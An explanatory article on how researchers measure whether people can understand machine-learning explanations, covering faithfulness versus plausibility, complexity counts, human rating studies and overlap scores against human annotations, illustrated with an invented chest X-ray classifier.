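# Measuring whether people can understand a model's explanations: metrics, expert checks and their limits

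## What is measured, and why the correct explanation is usually unknown

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to tell people why a machine-learning model does what it does. Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through arithmetic on millions or billions of learned numbers. Anyone with access to the network can look up these numbers, but people cannot read them as reasons for an output. Doctors, judges, regulators and developers often want reasons, either to decide whether to act on an output or to find out what a model has learned. An explanation is any account of why a model gave an output. It has to suit its reader and be true of the model, and meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee meeting the other.

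Explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, software usually draws these numbers as a heat map. Rules and decision trees state conditions and outcomes, such as "if the temperature is above 38 and the cough has lasted a week, predict pneumonia". They may be the model itself or a simpler imitation of it. Concept explanations list properties that a person would recognise, such as "cloudy patch, lower left lung", with a weight for each. A written rationale is a short justification in ordinary language, such as "The lower left lung is cloudy, which suggests infection." A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer.

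In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose automatic metrics for scoring explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Of these, 25 apply to feature attributions, far more than to any other type of explanation. The reviewers found only two groups that had been used for explanations in ordinary language, though they thought others could be adapted.

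### A classifier that looks at the wrong part of the X-ray

In an invented example, a hospital group trains a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Most of the pneumonia images come from one hospital, whose technicians place a small metal marker in the corner of every image. The marker predicts the label well, so the classifier relies on it and largely ignores the lungs. Two explanation methods produce heat maps for the same X-ray. One, the lung map, highlights a cloudy patch in the lung, and the other, the marker map, highlights the corner.

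Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the model's output. Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches the reason people expect or would themselves give. The lung map is plausible but unfaithful, and the reverse is true of the marker map, so a radiologist who approved the lung map and rejected the marker map would be wrong about the classifier in both cases.

Later surveys usually credit this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), although the terms come from earlier work. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that many researchers conflated the two properties, often without naming either. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst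 case there, because nothing about it would make the judge doubt it. A developer can easily produce such explanations by training a separate text generator on reasons that people wrote. Its output will sound human but have no guaranteed connection to the model's computation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness is a matter of degree. A readable explanation approximates what the model did, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. They thought it more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

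Three further properties concern what readers can do with an explanation and whose knowledge it agrees with. Comprehensibility is how well a given group of readers can grasp an explanation and use it correctly. Simulatability is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Researchers often report it as a gain over a no-explanation baseline, meaning the score on the same test items when the explanation is withheld. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) sets it out as a subtraction:

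gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

A radiologist who studied a batch of lung maps would predict "pneumonia" whenever the lung looked cloudy, but would probably have guessed that without any map, so the gain is close to zero. Marker maps would let the radiologist predict the output correctly even for a healthy lung with a marker in the corner. The test must include such images, because if cloudy lungs and markers always occur together, readers of either map will score equally well.

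Expert alignment is how closely an explanation's claims match the evidence and reasoning that specialists in the field consider relevant. It differs from plausibility in whose expectations count. A patient might accept a heat map highlighting the heart as a reason to diagnose pneumonia, but a radiologist would not. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly notes that a user may find an explanation meaningful even if it misdescribes the model, contains factual errors or would be rejected by specialists.

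Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) describe a closely related notion, which they call justifiability, in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. One model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes. In their example, a model predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which anyone can apply but which doesn't agree with anything people know about weather.

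### One word, several meanings

Published work does not use these terms, including comprehensibility and plausibility, consistently. At a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, the philosopher Timo Speith presented early results from a review of 160 publications. The publications proposed nearly 250 properties in total for judging explanations, many of which were synonyms or partly overlapped. *Explainability in Focus*, edited by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, is the record of the seminar.

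One tradition defines comprehensibility by successful use. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie reserved the term "ultra-strong" for machine learning that teaches its result to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in 2018, which *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) restates. They measure a program's comprehensibility for a given population by having its members study the program briefly, taking it away, and then finding their mean accuracy when they use it to classify new material drawn at random from the program's domain. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare two models instead, and count as more comprehensible the one that people apply to new cases with fewer mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*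 (2026) still makes correct use by people the test.

Dembinsky and colleagues cite three other works that define comprehensibility as similarity to the rationale a human expert would choose, but they classify that idea as plausibility. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), which grades explanations from models that classify images, combines both senses in one rubric, under which an explanation should be simple and accessible and its descriptions should resemble those of human experts. However, the five grades range from "highly complex" to "no complexity", so none separately measures resemblance to experts.

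In the X-ray example, the rule "If there is a marker in the corner, the classifier outputs pneumonia" is very easy to apply and would score very well on Muggleton's measure. But it is barely comprehensible under the expert-likeness definition, because no radiologist would give it as a reason for a diagnosis.

The meaning of plausibility has shifted in a similar way. Jacovi and Goldberg used the term for how convincing an explanation is to people. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), states that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful, and it treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022), in *Interpretation Quality Score for Measuring the Quality of Interpretability Methods*, describe plausibility as how sound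 and cogent an explanation seems to a human. But they compute it as the overlap between the words a method marks and the words annotators mark, without asking anyone whether the explanation is convincing. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, defines plausibility as alignment with human annotations.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility differently, as the fit between an explanation and the user's understanding of how the model works. By this definition, an engineer who already suspected that the model relied on the marker would find the marker map plausible, but a radiologist who had never heard of the problem would not. Two published plausibility scores may therefore measure very different things, so a reader has to check how each was calculated.

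### Why the radiologist's outline is no answer key

A ground-truth explanation is the correct account of why the model produced its output, and other explanations could be scored against it. One is almost never available for a trained neural network. The most readily available substitute is a human annotation. For example, a radiologist outlines the cloudy patch, and software checks how much of each heat map falls inside the outline. The lung map scores high and the marker map scores zero.

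The outline may be correct about the patient, but it contains no information about the classifier. Suppose the hospital group retrains the classifier on images with the markers cropped out, so that it now has to use the lungs. The radiologist's outline does not change, so the lung map receives the same score as before, even though it was unfaithful to the old classifier and is roughly faithful to the new one. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that alignment metrics in general compare explanations with prior knowledge, which is independent of the model.

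It is nevertheless common to treat annotations as the correct answer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, write that words highlighted by annotators "could serve as the ground-truth explanations", though the passage is about plausibility, where this assumption matters less. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, the largest group of metrics, with 119 supporting references, compares explanations with an annotated or purpose-built dataset. The reviewers caution that there is no reason to assume human and model rationales coincide, and that a truthful explanation of an implausible model will score badly.

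Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement altogether as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. This seems right in ordinary cases, but researchers who plant a cue such as the marker, and confirm that the model depends on it, know part of the correct explanation.

Alignment with human expectations also has some value. *ExSum* (2022) accepts that for some models a correct explanation should score low on alignment, but argues that the more familiar of two equally correct explanations is easier to understand and may be preferable. The radiologist's annotation is also useful once someone has established by other means that the map is faithful. If the map then misses the radiologist's outline, that is evidence of a fault in the classifier, which the hospital group would want to know about.

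Without that independent check, the radiologist cannot tell whether an odd-looking map means that the classifier is relying on the corner or that the classifier is sound and the explanation method is broken. A sensible-looking map can also mislead, since a flawed method can produce one for a flawed model. Dembinsky and colleagues lay out the four combinations of sound and flawed models and methods, and note that misreading them leads people to lose trust in a model that works or gain trust in one that does not.

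Researchers therefore use proxy metrics, which are easy to measure and stand in for the quantity of interest. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies for faithfulness rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it, that conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and that how to validate the measurements is still an open problem.

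### Three levels of testing, and what they cost

Researchers can test experimentally whether an explanation helps people, even when they don't know the correct explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts such evaluations into three levels, and most later work uses this scheme or a variant.

| Level | Who does what | In the X-ray case | Cost |
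|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Domain experts do the real task, or a shortened version of it | Radiologists diagnose patients with and without heat maps | Scarce and expensive participants, careful experimental design, results tied to one application |
| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simplified task | Volunteers see a heat map and an X-ray and predict the classifier's output | Cheaper, with a larger pool of participants, but still needs time and usually ethics approval |
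| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part; software computes a proxy | A program counts how many pixels the heat map highlights | Little money or time, but somebody must already have shown that the proxy tracks what people can use |

Doshi-Velez and Kim intended the easier levels of evaluation to rely on results from the harder ones. For example, a count of highlighted pixels is informative if earlier experiments have shown that people do better with fewer of them. They listed which proxies suit which real tasks as an open problem. They also asked that experiments with experts include a demanding comparison with how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of work on language models, reports that researchers in that field rarely attempt the top level because it takes a long time and serves only one application.

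Even the top level measures whether an explanation is useful, not whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the words more convincing, so they follow the model more often when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output.

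### How often researchers test with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many explainable AI papers included a human study. Over three months, they worked with a professional librarian on keyword searches of titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of scientific literature. A broad search for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning" returned 18,254 papers from the past decade. A narrower search kept the 253 that also contained a phrase suggesting tests with people. Three people scored each of these papers and set aside 16 as off topic. They found that 128 of the other 237 included some form of human study. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

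The percentage depends heavily on the second search, which required "human", "user" or a close variant shortly before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment. It would also have missed a paper that describes its experiment only in the main text. The search excluded workshop papers and papers in other languages. The 18,254 papers include some that never set out to help a human user, such as studies that use explanations for scientific discovery.

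Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%, but the error may be larger than that. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Meike Nauta and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five had tested with users. That is nearly thirty times the keyword figure of 0.7%, although the two samples contain different kinds of paper. About one in three of the 300 papers relied on anecdotal evidence alone, typically a few examples that look reasonable. Smaller surveys vary widely. In one, 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included user testing, and in another, none of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop did. The 0.7% is best read as a floor, but it seems safe to conclude from any of these counts that most papers in the field involve no test with people.

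The 128 studies vary in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three domain experts. Many recruited college students to stand in for doctors, pilots or security analysts. Suh and colleagues also found that many evaluations only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no, or had them choose between the new method and a plainly worse alternative.

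## Complexity counts and readers' own ratings

Researchers without participants can still use software to count the parts of an explanation. For a set of rules, the software counts the rules or their conditions. For a decision tree, it measures the depth, the largest number of questions between the top of the tree and an answer. For a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, the usual count is the number of nonzero weights. For a written rationale, it is the number of words. Developers can also use a count during training by penalising a model for each extra rule or weight.

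The usual justification for complexity counts comes from research on memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory, the short-term store they use while reasoning. The counts differ in what they treat as an item. Anyone who counts rules assumes that readers have to keep the whole set in mind, or at least search all of it. The depth of a tree is a suitable measure when readers follow one path and only have to remember the answers along it. The number of non-zero weights matters when readers do the sum in their heads, and the number of words affects reading time more than memory.

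The same model can look much more or less complex depending on what is counted. ProtoTree is an image classifier built as a decision tree. The version its developers trained to identify birds has 511 decision points, but it classifies any one image in at most ten steps. In pilot studies for *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues found that this was still too much for participants, so they asked people to make only the last two decisions.

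Miller's limit also depends on what readers already know. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, give the example of the nine letters CIAFBINSA. Someone who reads them one at a time has nine items to remember, but someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA has three.

Explanations with almost nothing in them get the lowest counts. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that a model which always predicts the most common outcome is very easy to interpret, but people would rarely accept it as an explanation. A count is also unrelated to faithfulness. In the X-ray example, a heat map that highlighted one random pixel would have a lower count than both the lung map and the marker map.

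### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Lage and colleagues tested several kinds of complexity separately. They handwrote sets of rules like those that learning algorithms produce, and told participants that a machine-learning system had used them to recommend meals or medicines to aliens. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens' preferences, so they had to rely on the rules. Each question gave three observations about an alien. Participants worked out a recommendation, checked a given recommendation, or decided whether a given recommendation would still be right if one observation changed.

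The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. They kept data from only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already use such rules. Two experiments varied length, from two to ten lines and from two to five terms in each rule's outcome. Two varied the number of new concepts, from one to five. A concept was a combination of conditions, such as "rainy and grumpy", that readers had to work out before applying a rule. The last two varied how many times the same condition appeared.

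New concepts slowed people down most, adding about 20 seconds over the range tested, compared with about 10 seconds for length and a few seconds at most for repeated conditions. In a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor separately, an extra concept added about six seconds and an extra line about one. On these figures, shortening a rule set by five lines but introducing one new concept would not have made people faster.

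People were slower still when the rules defined a name for a combination of concepts and then used the name, taking 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer than when the rules spelled out the combination each time. The CIA example differs because its readers already know what the CIA is, whereas participants had to learn the aliens' concepts on the spot. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may also have made the rules harder to scan.

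None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, and they think any effect therefore showed up in response times instead. Participants also rated how hard each explanation was to use, from 1 to 5, and these ratings largely followed the response times. This suggests that researchers might be able to ask people for ratings instead of timing them. But Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so they may simply have disliked the slow questions.

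### Small models and the mistakes people miss

People may be able to apply an explanation quickly and still get no help from it in deciding when to trust the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied both abilities in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. With each model, some participants could see the weights, while others saw a black box that gave only its prediction. The two models made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

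For each apartment, participants in the first experiment guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, as the researchers had expected. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better, on average, by copying the model. The researchers recruited 1,250 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between groups, so they could have missed a smaller one.

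The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this prediction than people with a black box. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to match the rest of the United States, found the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant difference in how far the two groups strayed from the model's prediction.

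Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible weights were distracting people from the apartment. In their third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw any model, and those who were then shown the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than such people had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual layout, and the difference between visible and hidden weights almost disappeared. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, which also fits this account, people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing what the model would predict than any other group, including people who saw none.

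The number of features was therefore a reasonable proxy for how well people could predict the output of a model whose weights they could see. It was a poor guide to whether they would follow the model's correct predictions or notice its mistakes.

### When people prefer the longer rule

Researchers who build rule-learning software have long treated shorter rules as more interpretable, but their algorithms favour short rules because simpler models tend to stay accurate on new data. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that this reason has little bearing on how readers judge rules. They collected about 3,000 judgements of learned rules from 390 people in four domains to see which rules people would accept as explanations. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two domains people preferred longer ones.

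They link this result to several known biases in human judgement. One is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge two things together as more likely than one of them alone, usually because the combination matches people's picture of a typical case. Suppose one rule predicts pneumonia if the temperature is above 38, and a longer one also requires a cough that has lasted a week. The longer rule may sound better for the same reason, even though it covers fewer patients. People also tend to notice how often a rule was right but neglect how many cases it was tested on. This can favour longer rules, because each added condition leaves fewer cases.

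People also give more weight to things they recognise (the recognition heuristic), so a condition that mentions a well-known place or disease may seem more important than it is. An extra condition that supports a conclusion only slightly can make people less confident in that conclusion than they would be without it, which is known as the weak evidence effect.

The preference for longer rules may be partly sensible, because adding a condition can make a rule more accurate for the patients it still covers.

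### What a rating question asks

The most direct alternative to counting is to ask people what they think. In a typical study, participants rate an explanation on a five- or seven-point scale and the researchers report the average, though its meaning depends on how the question is worded.

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, put six questions to people who rated explanations of image classifiers. Raters judged whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class (a question about plausibility), whether it could be trusted, and whether it was easy to understand. They also had to say whether people of any age, country or culture could understand it, which they could only guess. The other two questions were about how much the explanation changed after the researchers altered the image. An explanation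 can rate well on one question and poorly on another. In the paper's example, a heat map that highlights a dog as the reason for predicting "cat" is clear but implausible.

When people rate their own understanding, they report whether they feel they have understood, and they can be wrong. Researchers can check this by asking questions with right answers. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, did so with 46 people with technical training. Each participant studied feature attributions from either LIME or SHAP, two widely used methods, for a model that sorted Boston apartments into price classes. They then answered multiple-choice questions, such as which two features most influenced a prediction of "low price". A right answer earned two points, a wrong one lost a point, and "I do not know" scored zero.

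Scores for SHAP fell significantly when the apartment was close to the boundary between two price classes. A general question about clarity could easily have missed this. In a trial run, participants had interpreted features such as the crime rate using their own ideas about housing instead of reading what the explanation showed, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. In a study that keeps the familiar names, a high rating may partly mean that the explanation matched what the rater already believed.

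Stated confidence can also differ from behaviour. In the first apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were more confident in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow the model more closely. This small difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

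### Convincing explanations for wrong predictions

A useful rating of an explanation should fall when the model's prediction is wrong. Kim and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 people and four ways of explaining image classifiers. Two produce heat maps, and the other two, including ProtoTree, match parts of the image to small patches of training images. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

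In the other task, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so that people could not use their own knowledge. Participants were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations evidently contained some useful information, but much less than the ratings implied. Participants still said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations.

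An explanation of a wrong prediction can be both convincing and faithful. For example, a classifier may have relied on the beak and wing that a heat map highlights and still confused two similar birds. Researchers can rule out faithfulness in experiments with large language models by choosing a wrong answer themselves and instructing a model to argue for it. The text cannot faithfully describe how the model reached the answer, because the researchers supplied that answer.

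Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, did this with 500 commonsense questions. For each question, they selected an answer only slightly worse than the correct one. Annotators rated how convincing it was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading an argument for it. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for arguments by GPT-4, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5. All three increases were statistically significant, but only the first was large. The average ratings before the arguments also differed by up to 0.78 between the three sets, although the questions appear to have been the same. That difference is larger than any of the three increases, which shows how much an average can depend on who does the rating.

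Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, compared right and wrong answers. They took 100 commonsense questions from two datasets, each with the right answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against every answer. They collected 3,000 ratings on a five-point scale with every point labelled, from "impossible" (1) through "plausible" (3) to "very likely" (5). They compared these with ratings from an earlier study, in which people saw the same answers without any argument.

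Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' average plausibility ratings by 0.47 on one dataset and 0.45 on the other, while arguments for right answers lowered theirs by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer makes readers doubt that it is obvious, which resembles the weak evidence effect. Raters did not come to believe the wrong answers, whose average rating stayed just below "plausible", but the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank by more than two-fifths.

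Both changes moved ratings closer to the middle of the scale. A tendency to give less extreme ratings when there is more to read may explain part of this, but not all of it, because arguments against the wrong answers lowered those answers' already low ratings by almost another half point.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found the smallest gap in readers' trust between correct and wrong answers. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Average trust was 4.59 for correct answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

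However, these averages include only the roughly 65% of trials in which participants said the explanation was the reason for their rating. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. Over all trials, trust was about 0.37 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The researchers had also discarded the explanations that scored lowest for trustworthiness in an automatic check, so the rest were probably more persuasive than usual.

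On easy questions, people rated wrong answers 3.69 and correct ones 4.98, but on hard questions they trusted the wrong answers slightly more. Ratings therefore seem least reliable when people cannot check the answer themselves, which is when they most need an explanation.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that researchers too often ignore how much expertise their raters have. Technical terms, for example, may convince a layperson but not a doctor. The paper is an opinion piece without new data, but the results of Fan and colleagues support its argument. An average rating is hard to interpret without knowing whether the raters could have spotted a mistake.

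### Ratings of helpfulness against measured performance

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, collected ratings and measured performance in the same experiment. They took problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong. The experiment had five groups of 25 people, which saw different explanations or none. People who saw an explanation also said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

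| What participants saw with the answer | Rated helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

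People rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. But another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote that argument after the researchers gave it DeepSeek R1's answers, and V3 had played no part in reaching them. People rated R1's own reasoning trace lowest, although a trace is not guaranteed to be faithful either.

The ratings also didn't help much in identifying which explanations improved people's judgement. They ranged from 56.5% to 83%, while accuracy with an explanation varied by only about four percentage points, and the lowest-rated explanation tied for the highest accuracy. These accuracy differences could easily be chance, since each group made only about 200 judgements, and so could the rise in accepted wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0% with a one-sided argument.

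In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, and accepted considerably more of the right ones. These results do not quite fit the researchers' conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct.

A helpful rating may largely mean that the person believed the answer. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they rated the reasoning trace as helpful, and 35.6% of the time when they did not. Their judgements were correct 55.8% of the time when they rated the trace as helpful, and 66.7% of the time when they did not. A developer who selected traces by these ratings would therefore have favoured the ones that went with worse judgements.

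### Training a network to predict the ratings

Researchers have to run a new rating study for every new explanation method. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to avoid this with PASTA, a system that predicts how people would rate an explanation. They first collected ratings of 20 explanation methods, applied to several image classifiers. Twenty-four people answered the six questions described above, giving about 633,000 ratings, or roughly 26,000 each. Each explanation received five ratings per question. A psychologist helped design the training and monitoring of the raters.

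The system first uses an existing model that handles both images and text to convert the explanation into a list of numbers. This model receives a heat map as a picture laid over the original image, and a concept explanation as a sentence listing the concepts. A small network then learns to predict the most common of the five ratings from these numbers and the class label. The researchers tested the system on images and explanation methods that they had kept out of the training data.

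A network trained in this way will reproduce its raters' preferences. These 24 people generally preferred heat maps to concept explanations, and they rated heat maps from ResNet50, an older type of classifier, higher than those from newer ones. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that many explanation methods were developed with ResNet50, which may be why they work better on it. A new concept explanation may score badly because these raters preferred heat maps, even if doctors or engineers would find it more useful.

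Using only the most common rating also removes disagreement. If three raters find an explanation clear and two find it confusing, the network learns to rate it as clear. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to treating one human view as the standard, especially for subjective tasks, where people can reasonably disagree.

The network also receives no information about how the classifier works, so the lung map, like the radiologist's outline, would get the same score whichever part of the X-ray the classifier relied on. Kazmierczak and colleagues propose using the score to build explanation methods that people find easier to interpret. Used alone, the score would reward a method for producing lung maps even when the classifier relied on the marker. They also suggest plotting the score against a separate measure of faithfulness, which could identify such a method if that measure is reliable.

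## Overlap with human annotations

People can mark the words or image regions that justify the correct label once, and software can then compare these marks with the ones each explanation method produces. This is another way to avoid a new rating study for every method. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, lists such overlap scores among the standard measures of plausibility.

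### How the scores work

Suppose a person marks six words in a film review as reasons for calling it negative. An explanation method marks five words, three of which are among the person's six. The usual scores are:

precision = share of the method's words that the person also marked = 3/5 = 0.60

recall = share of the person's words that the method also marked = 3/6 = 0.50

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.55

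intersection over union (IoU) = words both marked / words either marked = 3/8 = 0.38

F1 is an average that stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a method gains little by marking almost everything. F1 and IoU always rank two explanations of the same text in the same order, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). For images, the same formulas apply to pixels instead of words. For written rationales, researchers often count the word sequences that an explanation shares with one a person wrote.

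Most methods score every word, and someone has to decide how many of the highest-scoring words count as marked. In the table below, the method's scores stay the same and only this cut-off changes.

| Words kept | Also marked by the person | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Top 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Top 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

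Many papers add a second threshold by reporting "IoU F1", which counts an explanation as a match only if its IoU is above 0.5. The top seven words would then count as a match, but the top five would not.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not require choosing a cut-off. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible cut-off. The area is 1 if every word the person marked ranks above all the others. A random ranking scores roughly the share of words that the person marked, so 0.6 may be excellent for one dataset and no better than chance for another.

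The pointing game, an even simpler metric, checks whether the highest-scoring point of a heat map falls inside the region a person outlined. The hit rate is the share of images where it does. This metric can contradict IoU. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows a heat map for fluid around the lung that has an IoU of only 0.08 with the radiologists' outline but counts as a hit. In another of the paper's examples, the IoU is 0.68 but the highest-scoring point falls outside the outline.

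### ERASER and HateXplain

The idea of having annotators highlight their reasons dates from 2007, but overlap scores became common in work on text with *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark, or shared collection of data and metrics. It brings together seven existing datasets with human highlights. The texts range from pairs of short sentences to full reports of medical trials, which average nearly 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words).

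For six of the datasets, the researchers also checked how well people agreed with each other. Individual annotators' average F1 against a majority vote or the existing highlights ranged from 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 for checking claims against sources. These figures are a rough upper limit on how well any method can score.

Random word rankings can score surprisingly high. On a set of commonsense questions, they had an AUPRC of 0.594, compared with 0.606 for attention weights (the numbers a network uses to combine information from different words) and 0.544 for LIME. Without the random baseline, a reader might have taken attention weights and LIME for moderately good explanations.

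The instructions to annotators also affect the scores. People often mark only enough evidence to justify a label, so a method that finds a different, equally good passage loses precision. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive highlights for some of the datasets to reduce this problem. In e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence for the "neither" cases. A method that marks words in the first sentence in those cases will lose points even if the model relied on them.

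*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) applied the same scores to hate speech. The researchers collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, and three Mechanical Turk workers classified each one as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted the words that could justify that label. On average, they highlighted about 5.5 of the 23 tokens in a post, so the researchers used each method's top five tokens as its explanation.

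The most accurate classifiers in their tests used BERT, a language model from Google, but did not have the best overlap scores. The attention weights of the standard BERT classifier scored 0.130 on IoU F1, 0.497 on token F1 and 0.778 on AUPRC. If a paper reported only one of these scores, BERT's highlights could look very poor or fairly good, depending on which one it was.

HateXplain is still in use. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) tests a new classifier on it and describes it as the first hate-speech benchmark to take account of "the ground truth of explainability".

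### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as collapsed lung tissue or an enlarged heart, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings. The researchers scored the heat maps and the second group's outlines against the first group's. They left out pneumonia because it is diagnosed clinically rather than read directly off an image.

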